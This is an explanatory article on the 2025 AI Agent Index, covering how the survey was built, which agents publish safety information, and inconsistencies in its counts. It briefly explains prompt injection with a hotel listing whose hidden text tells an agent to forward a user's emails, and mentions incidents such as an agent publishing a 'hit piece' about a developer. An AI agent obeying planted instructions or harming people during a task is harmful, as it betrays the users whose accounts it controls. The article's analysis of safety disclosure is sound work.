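# The 2025 AI Agent Index and the Missing Safety Disclosures of AI Agents

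## What did the Cambridge researchers report about AI agents?

The AI Agent Index is a public database of what developers disclose about their AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps with limited human involvement. For example, it might search for flights, compare them and buy a ticket. The 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on the safety tests and safeguards of the agent itself. These four were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and no information about safety testing by anyone outside the company for 23.

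Leon Staufer, an MPhil student at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led the work. His co-authors came from MIT, Harvard Law School, Stanford, the University of Washington, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and elsewhere. Staufer, Feng and colleagues posted their paper, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), on 19 February and revised it in May. In June they presented it in Montreal at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The three headline counts stayed the same in the revision, but some others changed. The number of agents with known security incidents or concerns, for example, rose from five to eight.

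The University of Cambridge publicised the study on 20 February in an announcement titled *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. In it, Staufer argued that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the underlying language model while disclosing little or nothing about the agent built on it. The university also wrote that developers were "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, but the survey can't establish that. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so they couldn't distinguish a company that tests its agent thoroughly and publishes nothing from one that never tests.

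Staufer told reporters, in a story that Free Malaysia Today carried, that agents released over the previous year could work for longer without a human stepping in, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems." The researchers called for more transparency. Staufer also wanted tests suited to the context in which people use an agent, but conceded that such tests are very hard to do and that only the very big AI companies currently do them. To illustrate the stakes, he mentioned Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who had reported days earlier that an agent had published a "hit piece" about him.

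Much of the coverage credited MIT, which hosts the Index's website. Gizmodo, in *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online*, and heise online, in *AI agents*, both attributed the study to MIT's computer science laboratory. Gizmodo also reported that the researchers had accused the leading laboratories of "safety washing", meaning that they published reassuring principles while releasing only selected evidence. Staufer himself said only that he saw "a weaker form" of it. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) explained what the findings meant for retailers, whose customers were starting to use agents to make purchases.

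### From model to agent

An agent is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Most of the surveyed agents run on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. On its own, a model only takes in text or images and produces an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the *system* that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other applications.

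Turning a model into an agent takes scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it planning, memory, tools and permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for the second weekend in May, under €250, and a hotel near the old town. The agent then works in a loop.

1. The scaffolding passes the request to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer, such as a web browser, the user's calendar and a stored payment card.
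2. The model produces a plan and a first tool request, perhaps to check the calendar for clashes.
3. The scaffolding carries out that request and feeds the result back to the model as new text.
4. The model produces the next request, to open a flight search, and the cycle repeats for dozens of steps while the scaffolding stores notes on prices and dates.
5. Eventually the model outputs an instruction to press "Pay". The scaffolding either presses the button or stops to ask the user.

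Until the last step, the agent has mostly read things. When it presses the button, money leaves the user's account and an airline holds a reservation. Sending an email or deleting a calendar entry would also have effects beyond the text on the screen.

Given the same request, a chatbot without tools would write an itinerary. If it recommended a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio, the user could notice before paying. A chatbot usually causes harm through a person who reads its output and acts on it. That check is imperfect, since people also act on bad advice, but an agent can remove it altogether. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of agents, says that such systems "do not merely describe actions, they perform them." Its introduction adds that a small conceptual mistake can grow into an irreversible action.

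### The vocabulary of agent safety

The same booking example illustrates two safety terms used in the Index. A *guardrail* is a built-in limit or check meant to stop an agent from taking harmful actions. For example, a rule might require the agent to ask before it spends money. *Sandboxing* means running the agent in an isolated environment so that its actions cannot reach other systems. If the trip-booking agent downloads a malicious file while working in a virtual computer on the developer's servers, the file does not end up among the user's own documents.

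*Prompt injection* is an attack that plants instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page. The model receives the page and the user's request in the same stream of text, so it may treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. A hotel listing could contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. An agent is useful because it has access to things like email and calendars, as heise online pointed out, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gains the same access. Staufer noted that in 2025 security researchers had shown, in real products, that web pages could hijack a browser agent into executing commands and that attacks could pull private data out of connected services.

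*Third-party testing* is safety testing by people outside the company that built the system. For the booking agent, that might mean hiring a security firm to plant hidden instructions in hotel pages and count how often the agent obeys. The results would belong in the system card. A system card is agent-specific only if it covers the agent with its tools and permissions, not just a model such as GPT or Claude.

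The Index has eight safety fields to fill in for each agent: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal tests, third-party tests, benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing systems), bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws) and known incidents. Cambridge announced that 64% of the safety fields for browser agents were blank. The Nepali outlet eKantipur misread this figure, reporting in *Popular AI chatbots lack basic security transparency* (2026) that 64% of browser agents published no security information. The survey contained only five browser agents, and 64% of them would be 3.2 agents. The percentage was a share of their 40 safety fields, and the revised paper puts it at 60%.

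### Five levels of autonomy

Agents vary widely in how much they do before a person steps in. The Index describes this with a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which runs from L1 to L5 according to the role left to the user. Kevin Feng is also the second author of the Index. The paper illustrates the scale by following one request through every level, with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

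| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both work in parallel from a shared plan. The user hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take control. |
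| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example for a password or a sign-off on a consequential step. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch an activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else. |

In the trip example, an L4 agent would choose the flight and hotel and ask only before paying, while an L5 agent would also pay without asking.

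Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it cannot do much damage if its only tool is a calculator.

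A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean greater danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as an L5 agent that earns it unprompted. How well approval protects against harm also depends on how much attention the person approving pays, and the researchers list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of L4.

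Other scales do not match Feng's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng's scale reverses the two terms because it names the user's role rather than the AI's. The compendium also includes a statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas the Index places several products on the market at L5. Much of this conflict comes from differing definitions. One scale in the compendium reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can perform *all* tasks without oversight, while Feng's L5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand. Feng's levels are also used outside the Index. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at the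 higher levels.

The 30 surveyed agents fall into three kinds, and each kind tends towards its own part of the scale.

- Twelve are chat agents, which the user directs through a conversation or a command line. They include Claude, ChatGPT Agent, Manus and the programming tools Claude Code and Codex. They mostly operate at L1 to L3, taking a turn and then waiting for the user, although a single product can range higher when the user switches on a research mode.
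- Five are browser agents, which click, scroll and type on web pages or on a device's screen. Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon belong here, at L4 to L5, with little opportunity to intervene once a task is under way.
- Thirteen are enterprise agents, mostly platforms on which a business assembles agents for its own work, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot agents and HubSpot's Breeze. An employee sets one up at L1 to L2. Once in service it often runs at L3 to L5, and an incoming email or a change in a database can start it with no person present.

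The researchers judged that 13 of the 30 agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

### A snapshot from the end of 2025

The survey records what was public on 31 December 2025. Agents were changing quickly. In the previous two years, 24 of the 30 had first appeared or received a major upgrade to their agent features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, around that date, the most capable systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 25 minutes. A pop-up advertisement could derail an entire job. The length of software task that agents could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months, and they have since exceeded both task lengths.

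Use of agents has spread as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, describes agents as "rapidly becoming more powerful, common, and economically impactful". It cites the Index as one of its sources for agents' growing power and spread, and for the rising number of incidents they cause. In the same month, the consultant Tom Loosemore wrote *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses. Loosemore (2026) reported that agents were already filling in forms and making complaints on people's behalf, and were beginning to make payments unaided, though only "at the margins".

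The 2025 AI Agent Index does not include OpenClaw, the best-known newcomer, which became popular in early 2026, after the researchers had closed their list. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging apps. The developers on the list may also have published more since then, so a blank in the Index is evidence only about the end of 2025, and anyone choosing an agent today would need to check again.

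## How was the AI Agent Index made, and how reliable are its counts?

The researchers made the 2025 Index by reading what companies had published. They searched for candidate agents, selected those that met a fixed set of criteria, filled in the same form for each, and invited the companies to correct the drafts. They ran no safety tests of their own, so the Index counts public information. Its accuracy depends on how well seven people searched for that information and how consistently they judged it.

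### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues found candidates by asking the research modes of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 for the most significant agents on offer, specifying that these "should be actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". This produced 95 candidates, which the team compared with the 2024 Index, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, and AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. The team also consulted two experts on Chinese AI in case the searches had missed Chinese products.

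These cross-checks were worthwhile because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the three search tools and also ten of the 30 agents in the index. A tool biased towards its maker's products could have skewed the list of candidates, but not the choice among them, because the researchers applied the criteria themselves.

A candidate for the index had to meet all four agency criteria, at least one of three impact criteria, and all three practicality criteria. The table shows how each criterion applies to the paper's sample entry, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

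| Criterion | Requirement | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: autonomy | At least L2 on Feng's scale | L1 to L4, depending on the mode |
| Agency: goal complexity | Accepts a high-level task and reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own | Plans a task and takes several steps with different tools |
| Agency: interaction with its environment | Can change things on a computer and choose its tools | Edits files and runs commands |
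| Agency: generality | Copes with loose instructions and new tasks | Does many kinds of work by writing code |
| Impact: public interest | 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub | 348,625 searches in its peak month; 50,700 stars |
| Impact: market significance | Developer worth at least $1 billion | $183 billion |
| Impact: developer significance | Developer appears in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), or has signed one of two sets of safety commitments | Anthropic meets the first two conditions and has signed one set of commitments |
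| Practicality: public availability | The public can get the product | On general release since May 2025 |
| Practicality: deployability | Works with little set-up and no software engineering | Comes ready to use with a subscription from $20 a month |
| Practicality: general purpose | Can do general tasks in practice | Anthropic advertises it for coding, but it can do other tasks through code |

Claude Code meets each of the impact criteria, any one of which would have been enough, but it less clearly meets the practicality criteria. It runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands that many people without programming experience have never opened. The criteria also exclude agents that only write code. The researchers included Claude Code because it can do general work by writing and running programs, but they left out GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool. Both decisions are defensible,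 though another team could have decided differently.

An agent needs to meet only one of the impact criteria, so one from a billion-dollar company qualifies on impact even if hardly anyone uses it. The researchers describe the 30 agents as widely used, which is true of ChatGPT, but the criteria do not guarantee it for every product on the list. The search figures are estimates from Ahrefs, a company that sells web search data, for each product's five most popular search terms. Staufer and colleagues note that people may not search by name for an agent inside a larger product, and that enterprise agents attract fewer searches than consumer ones.

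Some companies sell both ready-made agents and a tool that customers can use to build their own. Where the two served similar purposes, the team combined them and described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. The agents that businesses actually build on a platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio may therefore have fewer powers, or more safeguards, than the platform's entry describes.

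### Filling in the fields

The team recorded 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Four fields hold data for the impact criteria, such as search volume and the developer's value. The other 41 include the product's name, price, legal owner, models, tools, approval rules, behavior on websites and safety tests. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only nine of these 41 are unchanged from the 2024 edition.

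Companies can hardly avoid disclosing some of the information in the index, such as a product's name, so the total number of blank fields is a poor measure of openness about safety. In the revised paper, the researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Those blanks include 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), but only 8% of the other 1,110 fields.

Seven of the paper's nine authors did the annotation. MATS, a research programme, paid stipends to two of them. Each annotator handled certain categories of fields for all 30 agents, so the same person would judge, for example, every company's approval rules. This makes the agents easier to compare because the same standard applies to all of them, but a mistake in that standard would affect how every agent is judged.

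At least one other annotator then reviewed each entry. Annotators disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields (under 3%) and settled these by discussion. This rate doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree, because reviewers saw the existing answers. A reviewer who sees "None found" may not search as hard as someone starting afresh.

The team also checked the annotations using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with web search. For each field, they gave the model the current annotation and asked it to look for primary sources, such as official documentation and developer blogs. They then asked it to turn its findings into a suggested annotation, with links, a confidence rating and a note of any discrepancy. An annotator compared the two versions, opened the sources and decided whether to change the entry. This could catch a document that both people had missed, but it wasn't a blind check, because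 the model was given the human annotation before it searched.

The prompts also told the model to ignore general information about the company, its other products and the underlying models. The human annotators had a similar instruction to describe the agent itself. An agent could therefore have blanks even if its company had published relevant safety material in a general policy for all its products.

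### Reading without testing

The annotators used official documentation, company blogs, help centres, governance documents and demonstration videos. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but did not analyse the code. Where they could, they opened accounts and tried the interfaces. They did not test whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction planted on a web page, or check how an agent identified itself to websites.

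Some entries still reflect an annotator's own use of the product. In the AI Agent Index's entry on *Comet*, Perplexity's AI browser, the annotator rated its autonomy at L4 to L5 and could not decide between the two because they had never seen the browser ask for approval. This was one person's experience, and someone who had asked Comet to buy something might have seen such a request.

Absences were harder to record. The team used "None found" when it had found no public information, "None" when it had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when the question did not fit the product. In the AI Agent Index's entry for *Browser Use*, a tool that automates tasks on websites, the annotator wrote "None" under user approval, meaning that the agent does not stop to ask permission, and "None found" under guardrails. Browser Use may have guardrails that its developer has never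 described, so the entry does not prove that it has none.

The same caution applies to the headline counts, such as the 25 agents with no published internal safety results. To find out whether the developer tested one of these agents, a customer has to ask.

The incidents field is harder to interpret than the other safety fields. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry has information in seven of the eight safety fields, including internal test results and outside testing, but "None found" for known incidents. That mark may only mean that nothing has gone wrong in public, whereas for test results it means the developer hasn't disclosed them. It counts as missing information either way, so an agent with no known incidents looks slightly less transparent than one with a reported attack.

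This changes the total only slightly. The revised paper lists known incidents or concerns for eight agents and none for the other 22. If all 22 are marked "None found", dropping the field would leave 113 blanks out of 210, or 54% instead of 56%.

Some of the published entries are also unfinished. The ChatGPT Agent entry lists compliance with standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT", and a sentence about monitoring in the Browser Use entry stops after three words. The researchers have made such defects easy to find and report by archiving the web pages they relied on, releasing the full set of annotations for download, and keeping a form open for corrections.

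### What the companies objected to

The team wrote to each company on 12 December 2025 with a link to the draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. The email explained what "None found" meant, so a company with a published safety report could have corrected the entry by replying with a link to it. By publication, 23% had responded in some way, but only four out of 30 had made substantive comments, which the researchers incorporated.

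The 23% could refer to either agents or companies, because the 30 agents come from 22 developers, and both seven out of 30 and five out of 22 round to 23%. Either way, most of the entries were published without a developer's confirmation. Companies that didn't reply may have agreed with their entries, or the request may never have reached the right person, especially as the four weeks included Christmas and New Year. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who replied.

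After the February release, the technology news site ZDNET reported objections from Perplexity, IBM and OpenAI.

Perplexity objected to the AI Agent Index counting a pending lawsuit, and vulnerabilities the company had already patched, as incidents. Amazon had brought the lawsuit over Comet's shopping features. Perplexity's objection to including the lawsuit was a good one, because an undecided legal claim does not establish that a product is unsafe. By May 2026 the Index no longer listed the lawsuit under Comet's incidents.

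The objection about patched flaws is weaker. The field's full title is "Any known incidents or reported vulnerabilities", and a flaw remains a reported vulnerability after the company fixes it. Researchers and customers have good reason to want a record of past flaws. But Perplexity could fairly ask for the entry to mention the fix, and the May version describes two security findings without giving the status of either. The paper's instructions add to the confusion by defining the field as "safety incidents in 2025", which suggests that something harmful happened, although a security firm can demonstrate an attack and report the vulnerability to the developer without anyone being harmed.

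IBM complained that the researchers had missed its public documentation. The AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* entry, on IBM's platform for business agents, lends this some support. As of July 2026, the annotator's answer on usage monitoring was still "Unclear, but assume it's available through Watson". But IBM's *Now GA*, an undated product announcement, says customers can monitor their agents' success rates and costs on a dashboard, and open the record of a single interaction to see what happened. The annotator should have found this announcement if IBM published it before the end of 2025, but if it came later, the entry was right for its date.

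The announcement does not fill the more important gaps in the Index's entry for watsonx Orchestrate, which still lists "None found" under risks evaluated, internal results and third-party testing. Monitoring helps a customer notice problems in an agent already in use, whereas a safety evaluation is meant to find problems beforehand and report how often they occur. Usage monitoring is also not one of the eight safety fields, so correcting it would not change the safety counts. The entry's remark that there "doesn't seem to be" a way to stop a running agent is more serious, and IBM could settle it by pointing to the relevant instructions.

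OpenAI pointed to its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Index already credits the company for this. Its ChatGPT Agent entry records that SecureBio, an outside organisation, did biological evaluations and red-teaming, and Staufer and colleagues name two OpenAI products among the four with agent-specific system cards. But the survey covers five OpenAI products, and testing one shows little about the others. A general statement that a company does red-teaming also gives the public no results to examine.

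None of the three objections would change the headline counts, but they show that individual entries can contain mistakes or imprecise wording. Anyone using the Index to choose between two products should therefore check the linked sources.

### What changed between February and May

The table compares the figures in the February paper with those in the May revision. The May revision corrects an error in the February paper, explained below, and its total for missing safety information also appears in the June conference version. The May counts for the three kinds of agent are calculated from the published percentages.

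| Count | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Blank fields, out of 1,350 | 198 | 227 |
| Blank safety fields, out of 240 | 133 | 135 |
| Browser agents, out of 40 | 25 (63%) | 24 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents, out of 104 | 67 (64%) | 69 (66%) |
| Chat agents, out of 96 | 41 (43%) | 42 (44%) |
| Agents with known incidents or concerns | 5 | 8 |

In February, Staufer and colleagues swapped the rates of blank safety fields for browser and enterprise agents. They reported that 64% of the fields (67 of 104) were blank for browser agents and 63% (25 of 40) for enterprise agents. But the browser agents have only 40 safety fields in total, and the 13 enterprise agents have 104. The 64% that the University of Cambridge publicised for browser agents was therefore the rate for enterprise agents.

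With the labels corrected, the safety fields changed very little between the two versions. Browser agents had one fewer blank field, enterprise agents had two more and chat agents had one more. The change for browser agents was an improvement of 2.5 points. Comparing the published percentages directly would put it at about four points because of the mislabelling.

The total number of blanks grew by 29, with only two in the safety fields and the other 27 in areas such as product details, governance or behaviour on the web. Both versions describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so the increase did not come from developers publishing less in the spring. It probably arose when the researchers reread their entries. For example, they may have decided that a vague sentence did not answer the question and replaced it with "None found". The reasons for the individual changes are not known.

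The incident field covers only 2025, so the rise in incidents must also come from a different reading of that year. In February the researchers named Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon and Comet. They did not name Claude Code, although its sample entry lists an "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", so it is probably one of the three additions. The count combines events as different as an espionage campaign and a flaw that researchers report to a browser company, so it cannot be used to rank agents by danger.

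### Four system cards, or fewer

The study's best-known number, its count of agents with agent-specific system cards, is one of its least reliable. Staufer and colleagues credit ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with such cards. But Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not in the AI Agent Index's list of 30 agents or in the paper's list of candidates.

Google's documents suggest why. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* presents it as a model for developers, who can add safety controls to what they build, including a service that assesses each action the model proposes before it is carried out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reports scores for tools that programmers reach through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The model is a component for making agents, so it would probably not meet the Index's requirement that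 a product work without software engineering. Google's announcement calls the safety document a "system card", but the document's title is "model card".

The product on the list closest to the Computer Use model is the Gemini app, whose agent mode the AI Agent Index dates to May 2025. The app has its own tools and permissions, so a report on the model is not a report on the app. Only three of the four products credited with a card are therefore among the 30 agents surveyed. The same correction applies to the statement that four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy had published a safety evaluation, because the website lists the same four products and the 13 agents are all drawn from the 30.

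Claude Code is harder to classify. In the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the fields for risks evaluated, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks all cite the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can run on. Under the annotation guide, tests of a foundation model alone do not count "unless properly contextualized". The tests in the Opus card arguably do count, because it has a section on the misuse of agents and reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how the model withstands attacks while using tools. But Claude Code has its own permission prompts and sandbox, and users can choose a different Claude model. On a strict reading, the card describes the model's behaviour as an agent and is not a safety report on Claude Code.

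That would leave two of the 30, ChatGPT Agent and Codex. In the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent, the researchers also count two products with a dedicated card, but those are ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so they evidently did not apply one definition throughout. Four is the most generous count, and stricter definitions leave even fewer products with agent-specific reports.

The paper's account of third-party testing has a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues say they found no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they name only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as having documented testing. That list omits ChatGPT Agent, despite SecureBio's work, and Claude Code, despite the Gray Swan test. The text presumably uses a higher standard than the index's data field, but the paper does not explain it. The figure of 23 is safer to quote because it covers agents for which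 the team found nothing at all.

A milder inconsistency is that the researchers discuss Browser Use in the paper as one of five browser agents, while the website classes it as an enterprise agent. The website's five browser agents are Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS, so adding Browser Use would make six. Six of Browser Use's eight safety fields are blank, so moving it would raise the May rate for browser agents from 60% to about 63% and leave the rate for enterprise agents at 66%. The ranking of the three groups would not change.

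The list of candidates also differs slightly from the text. It contains 96 names rather than the stated 95, and it omits Gemini CLI, a command-line agent among the final 30. These discrepancies do not affect the safety findings, but readers cannot fully retrace how the team narrowed the candidates to the agents it surveyed.

### What the sample leaves out

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour large companies and well-known products. Large developers qualify automatically on impact, while small ones can qualify through searches or GitHub stars. It is unclear from the survey how this affects the results. Large companies have staff to write safety reports, so a survey with more small developers might have found even fewer reports, but some small open-source projects routinely document their work in public. The survey's percentages apply only to these 30 products, not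 to AI agents in general.

The team read documentation only in English and Chinese, so they would have missed a safety report available only in Korean or Japanese, for example. This matters more for companies that serve one country than for those that sell worldwide, and the researchers warn that they may have understated the transparency of these local companies. Their search for candidates had the same limitation, so the list may also omit some of these companies' products.

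The 2025 AI Agent Index deliberately excludes specialist agents, such as those made only for legal analysis or only for programming, no matter how many people use them or how much harm they could do. It also excludes agents that companies use only internally. The researchers consider the systems inside the leading AI laboratories much more opaque than the products in the survey, and those systems may be more capable than anything on sale.

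The most important limitation is that completed fields average 14 words, which is enough to record that a document exists but not to judge the quality of the work behind it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, had the security firm PacketLabs carry out penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methodology or results. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, covers prompt injection, cyber misuse and several other risks, and names many of the tests. A count of completed fields gives every entry equal weight, so a company could improve its standing in the Index considerably by publishing a few vague sentences.

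## Which agents publish safety information, and which do not?

The agents with the most public safety information come from companies that also build the underlying models, especially Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that sell agent platforms to businesses publish a good deal about data protection but much less about how their agents behave in tests. Across all 30 agents, developers are most likely to publish safety information that doesn't include test results.

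### The eight safety fields

Staufer and colleagues give counts for seven of the eight fields, though for guardrails they count the agents without any.

| Safety field | Agents with information, out of 30 | What developers typically disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 21 | Limits on tools, defences against prompt injection, or optional modules for customers |
| Bug bounties | 18 | A programme through which outsiders can report flaws, with or without a reward |
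| Sandboxing | 9 | An isolated environment, mostly for programming tools and browser agents |
| Benchmarks | 9 | Scores for operating a computer or writing code |
| Known incidents | 8 | Attacks, misuse and reported vulnerabilities |
| Third-party testing | 7 | The name of an outside tester, sometimes with results |
| Internal results | 5 | Findings from the developer's own safety tests |
| Risks evaluated | No separate count | For seven agents, a system card covering catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |

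An entry in the index's guardrails field can describe protections built into an agent or ones the customer has to add. Eight agents limit what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce's Agentforce instead offer guardrails that customers can choose to add, so an agent may run without them. These platforms publish little information about the protection already built in.

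Sandboxing matters most when the other guardrails fail. The AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code is unusually specific about it. The agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and to that folder's subfolders. If that boundary holds, a malicious instruction might still trick the agent into damaging the project it is working on, but not files stored elsewhere on the computer, such as family photos. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandboxing.

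Seven agents have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, which is the nearest figure for the survey's risks-evaluated field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these cards, but they have ten products in the survey, so some of their agents apparently lack one. Most of the cards are also more about the model than the agent.

More agents have information on third-party testing than on internal results, probably because a developer can fill the third-party field by naming the tester but must report findings to fill the results field.

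The benchmarks field, "Benchmark performance and demonstrated capabilities", arguably covers capability rather than safety. The results for the nine agents with information describe how well they operate a computer or write code. A high score suggests that an agent can finish a task, but it doesn't show whether the agent would refuse a harmful one.

The eight agents with known incidents or reported concerns are Claude Code, ChatGPT, Manus, Opera Neon, Comet, Gemini Enterprise, Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's AI Agents. Only two of them, Opera Neon and Comet, are browser agents. Because the index has just five browser agents, that is a higher rate than three of 12 chat agents or three of 13 enterprise agents. Staufer and colleagues write that incidents "concentrate in browser agents", but one more or one fewer affected browser agent would change that group's rate by 20 percentage points.

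### How many fields are empty?

The safety fields make up 18% of the Index but account for 135 of its 227 blanks, or 59%. A safety field is about seven times as likely to be empty as a non-safety field.

On average, enterprise agents lack information in 5.3 of the eight safety fields, browser agents in 4.8 and chat agents in 3.5. The gap between enterprise and browser agents is small enough that three more blank fields among the five browser agents would reverse their order.

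The field-by-field counts do not match the total of 135 blanks. That total implies 105 filled fields, but the seven known counts add up to 77. The eighth field, risks evaluated, would therefore have to be filled for 28 agents and blank for only two. The Index lists nothing in that field for IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. Manus's only filled safety field must be its reported incident, so its risks-evaluated field is blank too. Comet's would then have to count as filled, although the researchers found no agent-specific safety evaluation for it.

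The researchers probably applied a stricter standard in their prose than in their total, so a vague remark about sandboxing would count as a filled field in the total but not as documentation in the prose. If only seven agents had information on risks evaluated, the stricter counts would leave 156 of the 240 fields empty, or 65%. The published figure of 56% may therefore understate how much information developers leave out.

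### The most and least documented agents

Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, although four of its entries rely on the system card for the Claude Opus 4.5 model. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer have the fewest filled fields, with one each. The one entry for Manus describes a security problem, so the Index contains nothing about how Manus's developer tries to prevent such problems.

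The chat group's average hides large differences between agents. Manus and Kimi account for 14 of the group's 42 blanks, while Claude Code has none. The developer seems to matter more than the type of product. Staufer and colleagues found the most extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The first three make seven of the 12 chat agents, which probably explains much of the group's better average.

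Perplexity's browser, Comet, has very high autonomy, but the company discloses little about its safety. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection. However, Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results, outside testing or benchmark scores for Comet itself, so customers cannot tell how often its defences fail.

### Thirteen agents at the "frontier"

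The AI Agent Index website attributes "frontier" autonomy to 13 agents, but neither it nor the University of Cambridge's announcement defines the term or lists all 13. The revised paper omits the figure.

The four products credited with a safety evaluation include ChatGPT Agent, which the researchers rate at L2 to L4, and Claude Code, which they rate at L1 to L4. If the team used Feng's scale and judged each product by its highest setting, the threshold can't have been above L4, but that isn't enough information for anyone outside the team to reconstruct the group.

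Taken at face value, the figure means that four of the 13 most autonomous agents (31%) have a published safety evaluation. None of the other 17 agents has one, because the same four are the only products credited with an agent-specific card. The more autonomous agents are therefore better documented as a group, but nine of the 13 still have no published evaluation.

### The charge of "safety-washing"

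Staufer and colleagues make a milder charge of "safety-washing" against companies that publish broad safety frameworks but disclose the evidence selectively. These frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out how a company intends to evaluate and manage the dangers of its AI. Developers refer to such a framework for fifteen agents but have published internal safety results for only five.

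There is a gap between the principles developers state and the results they publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index also contrasts safety disclosure with capability disclosure, but its benchmark figures are weaker evidence for this contrast than it suggests. Only nine agents report capability benchmarks, so most developers publish neither kind of score. The contrast is much clearer in the rest of the Index, where developers describe their products' tools, prices and uses in detail.

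The word "selectively" is harder to justify. It implies that a company has the evidence and chooses which parts to show, and the survey can't establish that. A company may never have run the tests, which would be worse for customers but would not be selective disclosure.

Developers may also have a good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of successful attacks could help future attackers. Staufer and colleagues considered this risk and published only incidents that others had already reported. But this risk doesn't justify publishing nothing. A company can report that an agent obeyed a planted instruction in, say, four out of 100 trials without printing the instruction.

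The researchers also worry that a company could cite its Index entry selectively to make inadequate safety measures look respectable. An agent with six filled fields might look well tested in an advertisement even if none of them contained a result.

### Certificates and test results at HubSpot

Enterprise developers usually present safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Staufer and colleagues' main example is HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which businesses build by filling in fields in a ready-made prompt. HubSpot requires human approval of an agent's actions by default, but a business can also set the agent to start automatically when a database record changes and work in the background without approval. The researchers rate that arrangement at L5.

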